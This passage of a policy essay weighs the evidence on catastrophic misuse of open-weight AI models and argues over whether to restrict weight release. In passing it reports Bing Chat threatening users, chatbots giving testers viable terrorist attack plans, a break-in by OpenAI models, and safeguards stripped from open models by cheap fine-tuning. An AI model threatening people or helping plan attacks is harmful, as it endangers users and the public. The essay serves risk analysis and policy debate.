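In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that "noninformative" priors, standard formulas meant to express ignorance, can give conflicting advice when nothing has happened yet, so starting from one may not spare an official the choice. After two years without an attack, one common formula gives an average estimate of 0.5 attacks a year and another gives 0.25. They also advise against using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate, which here would mean planning for three attacks in the next two years after seeing none in the last two. They prefer a prior that candidly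 uses everything known, which for open-weight models would include the trials with novices and the fine-tuning tests.

### Why a new model partly restarts the clock

The rule of three applies only to independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. A surgeon who repeats the same operation roughly meets this condition, but open-weight models do not, because the models available in December 2026 can do things that no open-weight model could do a year earlier.

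If we counted only the time since each model came out, the limits would be much weaker.

| Model | Weights public for about | Highest rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 years | 1.5 a year |
| gpt-oss | 16 months | 2.3 a year |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 months | 9 a year |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 month at most | 36 a year or more |

These figures are too pessimistic, since much stays the same from one model to the next. Releasing new weights does not suddenly change how many people want to commit mass murder or how difficult laboratory work is. One compromise is to count each month before GLM-5.3 as half a month, which lowers the limit for the period since its release from 9 to about 2.6 a year. But nobody can measure the right fraction, and it probably differs by subject. The old record may still be fairly informative about biology, but it is much less informative about computer attacks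 because GLM-5.3 can write exploits.

Years without an attack tell us less about the current risk if that risk has been rising. Suppose the rate of attacks doubles every year. Two years without an attack then rule out only a current rate above 2.8 a year, because the rate was lower earlier in that period. Even an infinitely long record without attacks would lower that limit only to 2.1 a year, since the distant years carry almost no information about the present. There is no evidence that the risk from open-weight models is doubling. However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more frequent conflict below the level of the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly as AI capabilities spread and help attackers plan. It also reports no sign so far that AI lets groups coordinate in ways that were impossible before.

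### Slow attackers and very large attacks

Attacks take time to prepare, so the first months without one after a model's release provide almost no evidence about its risk. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, began working on the nerve agent sarin in 1993 and first killed people with it in June 1994. If a group needed 18 months from downloading a model to carrying out an attack, only the last six months of DeepSeek-V3's two years would count, and none of GLM-5.3's four months would. The upper limit on the attack rate for DeepSeek-V3 would then rise from 1.5 to 6 a year.

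Outsiders may also learn of misuse late. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram in 2025 and 2026, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Many groups are probably slower to adopt it. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will take up AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that build up gradually. If so, we should expect little visible harm in the first year after a model's release, whether or not the model is dangerous.

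The size of terrorist attacks creates a separate difficulty because it follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few events account for much of the total harm. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 kill ten people each and the remaining one kills 100,000. The average is about 1,010 deaths per attack, but a record of 20 attacks has an 82% chance of containing only small ones, and its average would then be ten. Anyone who used that average to plan would underestimate the expected deaths per attack by a factor of about a hundred.

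Years without a catastrophe are also evidence mainly against frequent attacks. A kind of attack that kills 100 people once every two years causes 50 deaths a year on average, while one that kills a million people once a century causes 10,000. Two years without either are some evidence against the frequent kind but almost none against the rare kind, which causes 200 times as many deaths a year on average.

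*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. The name comes from the Roman poet, who remarked that people take the largest thing they have seen for the largest there is. Past data can sometimes help estimate the risk of larger events, though. Clauset and Woodard (2013) fitted heavy-tailed curves to about 13,000 terrorist attacks since 1968 and estimated that the chance of at least one as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 had been 11% to 35%. They could do this because they had data on thousands of smaller attacks, and nobody has a similar dataset for attacks that used open-weight models.

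### The forecasts that a clean record does refute

None of this makes the clean record worthless. It is strong evidence against anyone who predicted early disaster. Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% chance of a mass-casualty attack within two years and another gave 5%. The pessimist had allowed a 10% chance for what happened and the optimist 95%, so we should multiply the odds that the optimist was right by 9.5. (If investigators would recognise only one attack in five, we should multiply them by about 1.2.)

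Terrorism experts have made this kind of error before. In December 2008, a commission appointed by the US Congress warned that, without urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. No mass-casualty attack with such a weapon followed. A history published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in September 2026 finds that the chemical and biological terrorism people feared after 2001 stayed crude and killed few, although its author thinks AI may change this. Another article from the center argues that many predicted uses of AI by terrorists remain hypothetical because terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, adds that false alarms do harm, as warnings about high-technology threats in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the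 attackers it actually faced.

Such a check depends on how the forecast is worded. The commission's forecast was about the use of a weapon, not the number of deaths, and in April 2013 somebody posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. The letters hurt nobody, but a strict reader could call the forecast correct. The astronomer Martin Rees bet that an act of bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against it. Covid-19 made far more than a million people ill, so the winner depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which nobody has established.

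The 2025 State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, used a clearer test. It predicted an AI-enabled attack serious enough for NATO or the United Nations to hold an urgent meeting. A scheduled debate, like the one the Security Council held that September, would not count. Nothing had met the test when the forecasters reviewed the prediction ahead of grading in October 2026.

Years without a catastrophe cannot refute a forecast about what AI models can do. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that in two to three years, without safeguards, AI might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. That period has ended without a known attack, but his forecast was about capability, so the proper test is an uplift trial. Similarly, MIRI expected no catastrophe from 2024's models, so the absence of one since then is not evidence against MIRI's view or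 for releasing much stronger models.

Broekaert and Clarke, who study terrorism, expect both stories of AI "pandemonium" and naive optimism to look wrong in hindsight. That seems right, but the prediction is too general to be proven wrong.

### How nuclear engineers learn without meltdowns

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the fault in time and the reactor was unharmed. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted. The warning from Davis-Besse had not reached the people who needed it, as with the near miss before the TWA crash of 1974.

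The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since searched systematically for such precursors, events that include some but not all of the failures needed for a disaster. Its engineers take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safety systems would also have failed. An event counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

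Adding these probabilities and dividing by the number of years gives an estimate of the accident rate. If there were ten events as serious as the damaged lid in 20 years, the estimate would be 10 × 0.006 / 20, or 0.003 accidents a year. Under the rule of three, it would take 1,000 years without an accident to show that the rate was no higher than that.

The engineers get the probabilities from fault trees. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose cooling fails only if both pumps fail, and each pump has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But if both pumps use one power supply that fails 0.5% of the time, the chance rises to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as high. The method is probably most useful for finding shared weaknesses like this.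 In 1978, reviewers found that the NRC's first large study of this kind had badly understated the uncertainty in its results. But the study had correctly identified small leaks and operator error as serious dangers before the Three Mile Island accident.

An open release has the same kind of shared weakness. Publishing the weights defeats both refusal training and the provider's monitoring, so the two are not independent barriers to misuse.

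Possible precursors for AI attacks already exist. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes tests by Tech Against Terrorism that three in five models failed. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that AI may have played a part. The arrest is the closest of these to a nuclear precursor, because somebody may have intended an attack and only some of the barriers held.

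We still lack the probability that each of these would have ended in disaster. The NRC has decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has comparable data on would-be attackers, who, unlike pumps, look for the weakest barrier. Insurers have some experience with this problem. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would still be judgements, but insurers would have to write down the scenario and a figure for its cost, and others could dispute both.

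### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

Researchers can also make forecasts and check them against what happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying forecasts to concrete, observable indicators and to the decisions they should inform. A usable forecast about open weights might be: "By the end of 2027, a court or government agency will have found that attackers used an open-weight model in an attack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people." If researchers assign a probability to that forecast, the outcome could show that they were wrong, or at least overconfident.

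The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich, appeared on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a failure has already happened and try to work out what led to it. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Because the predictions are about how an attack will happen, another year without one would leave them largely untested.

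Casper explained the reasoning in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview with Pazzanese (2026). The group counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Casper thought it fairly predictable that the harm would come through biology, chemistry or computer systems, the areas companies and government institutes already focus on, and that the attackers would probably have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

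Investigators could check the kind of attack within days, but it is a weak test of the nine predictions because the paper covers only cyber, biological and chemical attacks. An AI-planned bombing would fall outside its scope, and Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The damage criterion also favours computer attacks. NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, without help from a language model.

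Finding out what kind of model the attackers used would take longer. The provider of a closed service might find the conversations within weeks, but if the attackers ran an open-weight model at home and destroyed the computer, investigators might never know. The prediction is therefore hardest to confirm in the case that matters most for open release. If a closed model had helped with the attack, people would also be tempted to call it poorly safeguarded, and then almost no outcome would count against the prediction. To prevent this, someone would have to set the standard for adequate safeguards now, for instance a minimum score on a published safeguard test.

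The mistakes the paper warns about are easier to check for in the near term, because developers and governments make them before any attack. RAND's review found that only one of 37 open-weight model families released up to April 2026 met all its criteria for evaluation. Researchers could repeat that count in 2027 to see whether the result has improved.

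## Whether to wait for evidence of harm before restricting release

Governments have only partial measurements of risk and no record of catastrophe, but they still have to decide whether developers may publish their next models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

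### The argument for waiting

The argument for waiting is roughly that governments should restrict the release of weights only if they have evidence that release adds harm. On this view, nobody has that evidence for most risks, and restrictions would have large downsides, so developers should stay free to publish while researchers learn more.

Stanford HAI (2024) set out all of these premises in a comment to NTIA signed by 21 researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere. The signatories wanted "substantial empirical evidence" before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers. NTIA reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. Other commenters, such as Chilson and Whitehair, prefer enforcement after a harm because they doubt that anyone can identify harmful uses in advance. Politicians have used the argument too. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill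 on catastrophic risks, in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

The comment pointed out that restrictions would limit the benefits of open weights, which let companies adapt models to private data, let researchers in Thailand build a Thai-language model, and let outsiders study safety directly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that restrictions would hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and in nine of those countries the regions have no AI chips. A country without such chips can't train a competitive model, but it can download a small one and adapt it.

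These benefits are real, but people who want to measure only the risk a new model adds should also measure only the benefits it adds. A team building a Thai chatbot can often start from last year's open-weight model, so withholding one new model would hurt it much less than banning open weights altogether. Bengio and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous. It is less clear that they do for frontier models.

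The premise that evidence is missing is also weaker now. The 2024 comment already accepted that open models added to the harm from sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, and more evidence has accumulated since. Even for these images, its signatories thought the best place to intervene might be downstream of the weights. The US Congress intervened there in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Good evidence of harm therefore doesn't automatically lead to limits on weights, and someone who proposes to wait should say what the evidence would change.

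Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who signed the comment, and 19 others gave a fuller answer in July 2025. They argued that governments should act even while evidence is limited, and should use policy to produce more of it. Their proposals included incentives for testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers.

### The argument against waiting

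A government that wrongly holds back a harmless model can allow its release a year later, with a year's benefits lost, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. It should not give the two errors equal weight, because they do unequal damage.

The first clear evidence of harm may be the disaster itself. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. By the rule of three, nine safe flights exclude only failure rates above roughly one in three. Engineers had warned about the seals that failed, but the successful flights made the warnings easier to dismiss.

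Finally, evidence may be missing because nobody collected it, and Casper and colleagues describe several reasons why. Developers choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies that regulation would affect.

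The gap is even wider for open-weight models because the developer can't see how people use them. If a government acts only on recorded harm but doesn't require anyone to keep records, developers have a reason not to look for harm.

Poor measurement makes a lack of recorded harm less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Supporters of this argument sometimes overlook that an unmeasured risk may be small.

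### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. They compare his testimony with a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

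Bommasani's group draws on the same history, accepting that tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies and that oil companies misled the public about climate change. It concludes that policymakers need evidence that is both credible and usable. The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how to avoid repeating it.

The comparison is only partly convincing as a guide to open-weight models. People who sincerely want better evidence use much the same words as people who want delay. Tobacco companies also concealed what they knew, and by 1965 researchers had been comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers for more than a decade. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes involving open weights, and no public evidence shows that developers are hiding such data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which uses the same two industries to argue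 for early transparency, explicitly declines to attribute those industries' motives to AI companies.

There are also financial interests on both sides of this debate. Companies that sell closed models would gain if governments restricted free competitors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with such cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman may well be right, but OpenAI competes with Z.ai. Casper and colleagues raised a concern about the other side, complaining that a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others did not disclose five contributors' ties to AI companies. Bommasani's group listed such ties when it restated its case in 2025.

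The protection of the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues mention more briefly, seems a better precedent. Chemists predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the layer. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then limited the gases internationally and required countries to reassess the limits at least every four years. Countries soon tightened the limits. Governments thus acted on a prediction before anyone had observed the worst of the damage. But manufacturers already had cheap substitutes for the gases in spray cans, and the chemists' prediction was specific enough for researchers to test. Paid access to a closed model can substitute for open weights only for some users.

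### What supporters of open release reply

One argument against restricting release is that it prevents outside researchers from gathering evidence. They needed the weights, not just access through a company's service, to show that published safeguards failed under small changes of method. This is a good argument against a general ban but a weaker one against a delay, because a developer can give auditors full access to the weights before publishing them, and researchers can study many questions on older models. Releasing a model also provides little evidence about misuse.

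Restricting release can deprive defenders of tools. Axios reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards prevented leading US models from helping. Z.ai says GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of which it rates high or critical. Developers of closed models can give defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but the Hugging Face case shows that a defender who needs help quickly may not have it. How strongly this supports release depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them.

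*Other countries may release anyway.* Gomes thinks no single country can contain models that people can copy, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards foreign providers and unmonitored machines. The smuggling of AI chips supports the first claim. US prosecutors said in December 2025 that one network had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, which are much harder to smuggle than files. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips, but older hardware would lack them and nobody has shown that they work at scale.

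*Precautionary restrictions can continue indefinitely.* Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so an official who requires proof will never approve one. Even after a year of reassuring tests, somebody can ask for another year. This is a strong objection to any restriction set without specifying what result would end it.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a harmless model is worth 10 units to society if its developer releases it now, and 9 if the developer waits a year. A dangerous model brings the same benefits but also does 100 units of damage. During the year, testers catch a share *d* of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. The developer never releases the models they catch.

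| Choice | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −90 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 9 | −91 × (1 − *d*) |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing now is worth 10 − 100*p* on average. Testing first is worth 9 − 100*p* + 91*dp*. Testing is therefore better than releasing now when

*p* × *d* > 1/91

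The left side is the chance that the year of testing catches a dangerous model, and it has to exceed about 1.1%. The best choice depends on both numbers:

| Share of dangerous models the tests catch | 1% chance of danger | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release now | Release now | Never release |
| 50% | Release now | Test first | Never release |
| 90% | Release now | Test first | Test first |

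Two people who agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous may still disagree about delaying its release if only one of them thinks the tests would reveal the danger. If the tests can't detect anything, a year's delay is wasted. Option value is the economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, which can't be fully restored afterwards.

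The calculation also shows when to stop taking the precaution. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the tests catch half of dangerous models, passing them lowers the probability to about 2.6%, which is just high enough to justify a second year under the same assumptions. Passing again lowers it to 1.3%, which is too low to justify a third. It would make sense to stop sooner if the second year's tests would mostly repeat the first year's.

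The chance that another country will release an equivalent model reduces both the harm prevented and the benefits lost by withholding a domestic one. If there is an 80% chance that a foreign developer will publish an equivalent at once, withholding the domestic model prevents only a fifth of the expected damage, but it also gives up only a fifth of the expected benefits, because people can use the foreign model for good purposes too. Since both fall by the same proportion, the best choice stays the same. The argument that others will release anyway favours release only to the extent that withholding would lose the country something the foreign model can't replace, such as sales, influence or a trustworthy supplier.

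These results are sensitive to the size of the damage. If a dangerous model did 1,000 units of damage instead of 100, a year of testing would be worthwhile whenever it had about a 0.1% chance of catching such a model. Someone worried about a pandemic will therefore favour delay at probabilities that someone worried about fraud would ignore. The problems with trials, fault trees and clean records discussed earlier make *p* hard to estimate, while the weaknesses of the tests lower *d*.

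### Promises to act at a threshold

People who disagree about the probability of severe harm can still agree on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. A sceptic may accept strict rules for models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, because they don't expect any model to be able to do so soon. Someone more worried may accept fewer restrictions on weaker models in exchange. Bommasani's group recommends such if-then rules for this reason.

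If a rule restricts the release of open weights only after a warning sign, that sign has to appear in a closed model or in a test before release. If it first appears in a model whose weights are already published, the rule comes too late to restrict that model.

These rules require a metric that both sides accept in advance as tracking the danger, and a threshold that developers can't stay below by training to the test. Somebody also has to enforce the promise. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. A threshold in law would be harder to abandon, but also slower to correct if it proved to be in the wrong place.

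### Staged release and GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer gives larger and larger groups access to a model before publishing the weights. A recent example is GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and said it would hold back the weights. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported a two-week delay for additional safety evaluation.

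Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, describe a release in three stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened its paid service to more users, and published the full weights only after completing its evaluations and preparations. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over the model once the weights were published.

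Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them also grew. With a six-hour limit per task, it solved 130 of 869 exploit-building tasks, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2, although both models came from the same pretraining. A developer that had decided to publish before this last stage of training would have based the decision on a much weaker model.

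It is harder to tell whether the staging reduced the risk. The model card reports 16 benchmarks, three of them on security, but no results from the safety evaluation and no score that would have stopped the release. Z.ai also announced the two-week schedule before the evaluation was over. This looks more like a head start for defenders than a serious test, although it doesn't rule out a serious test. Two weeks is a short head start, since the median time to patch a flaw is 43 days. By early December, the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads in the previous month.

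A short delay can still be worthwhile. On the assumptions above, waiting two weeks would lose about 0.04 units, so if the chance of danger is 5%, the delay would be justified even if the tests caught just 1% of dangerous models. But this holds only if a bad result would stop the release. If the developer releases the weights on the announced day regardless, the delay can help only by giving defenders time.

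*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 did badly on exploit-building tests in July. But GLM-5.3 soon built working attacks on Firefox, which made Kimi K3's result a poor guide to open-weight models in general.

Staged release therefore needs metrics that testers can measure within days, and a result, chosen in advance, that would block the next stage. Testing the model after worst-case fine-tuning suits this best. Laboratory trials with novices take far too long.

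### Duties to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue the opposite for process rules, because requiring developers to register models, assess their risks or report incidents produces the missing information.

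The proposals from Bommasani's group overlap with many of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend, which narrows the dispute considerably. The 15 also include independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the measures and the United States one. California and New York have since added several.

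Developers may object to the burden, but Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this. That is less reassuring for small developers of open-weight models. Stanford HAI warned in 2024 against rules that weigh more heavily on such developers, particularly liability for uses they can't control. Requiring expensive tests only for models near the frontier would help. Developers may also object that the information might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer, convincingly, that this would happen only if the information persuaded people.

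Process rules written for closed models only partly suit open-weight models, because developers can do little to monitor use once people run the model on their own computers. Most of the evidence about open-weight models has to come from tests before release, and from website hosts and police afterwards. Process rules can work with less accurate metrics than any threshold can, since an imperfect measurement can still be useful if it doesn't trigger any action. But developers have to report their methods and how much testing they did in a standard way, or nobody will be able to compare the results.

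A duty to test also leaves open whether the developer can release the weights before anyone has read its report. If it can publish on the day it files the report, the evidence arrives too late to affect that release. Requiring the developer to wait until someone has read the report turns the testing rule into a brief restriction on release. The two camps still disagree about whether to require that wait, and the payoff table suggests that the answer should depend on the model.

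### Strengthening defences

Governments can also make attacks less likely to succeed, whoever supplies the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, and software companies can fix flaws faster. Stanford HAI preferred such measures partly because they also help against misuse of closed models and against ordinary criminals. They still work if another country publishes the weights, so they are the safest choice for anyone unsure whether to restrict release.

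Defences are not a complete answer, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related threats. Defences take time to build, so governments need to know the capability lag to estimate roughly how long they have. They also need measurements of the defences, such as the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen or how long users take to install a security fix. Those figures would help with release decisions, since a model does less damage where defences are good.

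### Where policy stands in late 2026

None of the three largest regulators has a general ban on publishing the weights of powerful models.

US federal policy has encouraged open-weight models since July 2025. The government's most forceful action so far concerned closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order of 12 June that required a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the country, could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide and restored them on 1 July. The same order would have done little to restrict access to a model whose weights were already public. Axios reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. State laws in California and New York require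 disclosure and incident reports but don't forbid release.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Developers of open-weight models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the accompanying voluntary code of practice recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models and instead encourages safeguards and clear documentation before release. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary published in February, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the European Commission's enforcement powers. Those powers include asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could remove an open-weight model from official download pages but could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

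The EU's rules also largely fail to cover people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Gomes calls this a blind spot, since removing safeguards takes very little compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens, the amount of hazardous text O'Brien and colleagues used to attack filtered models, would take about 7 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

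Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and China's official policy on weights is mainly guidance. According to Tse and colleagues, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. Z.ai presented the delay of GLM-5.3 as its own decision, so another Chinese developer with an equally capable model might choose not to wait.
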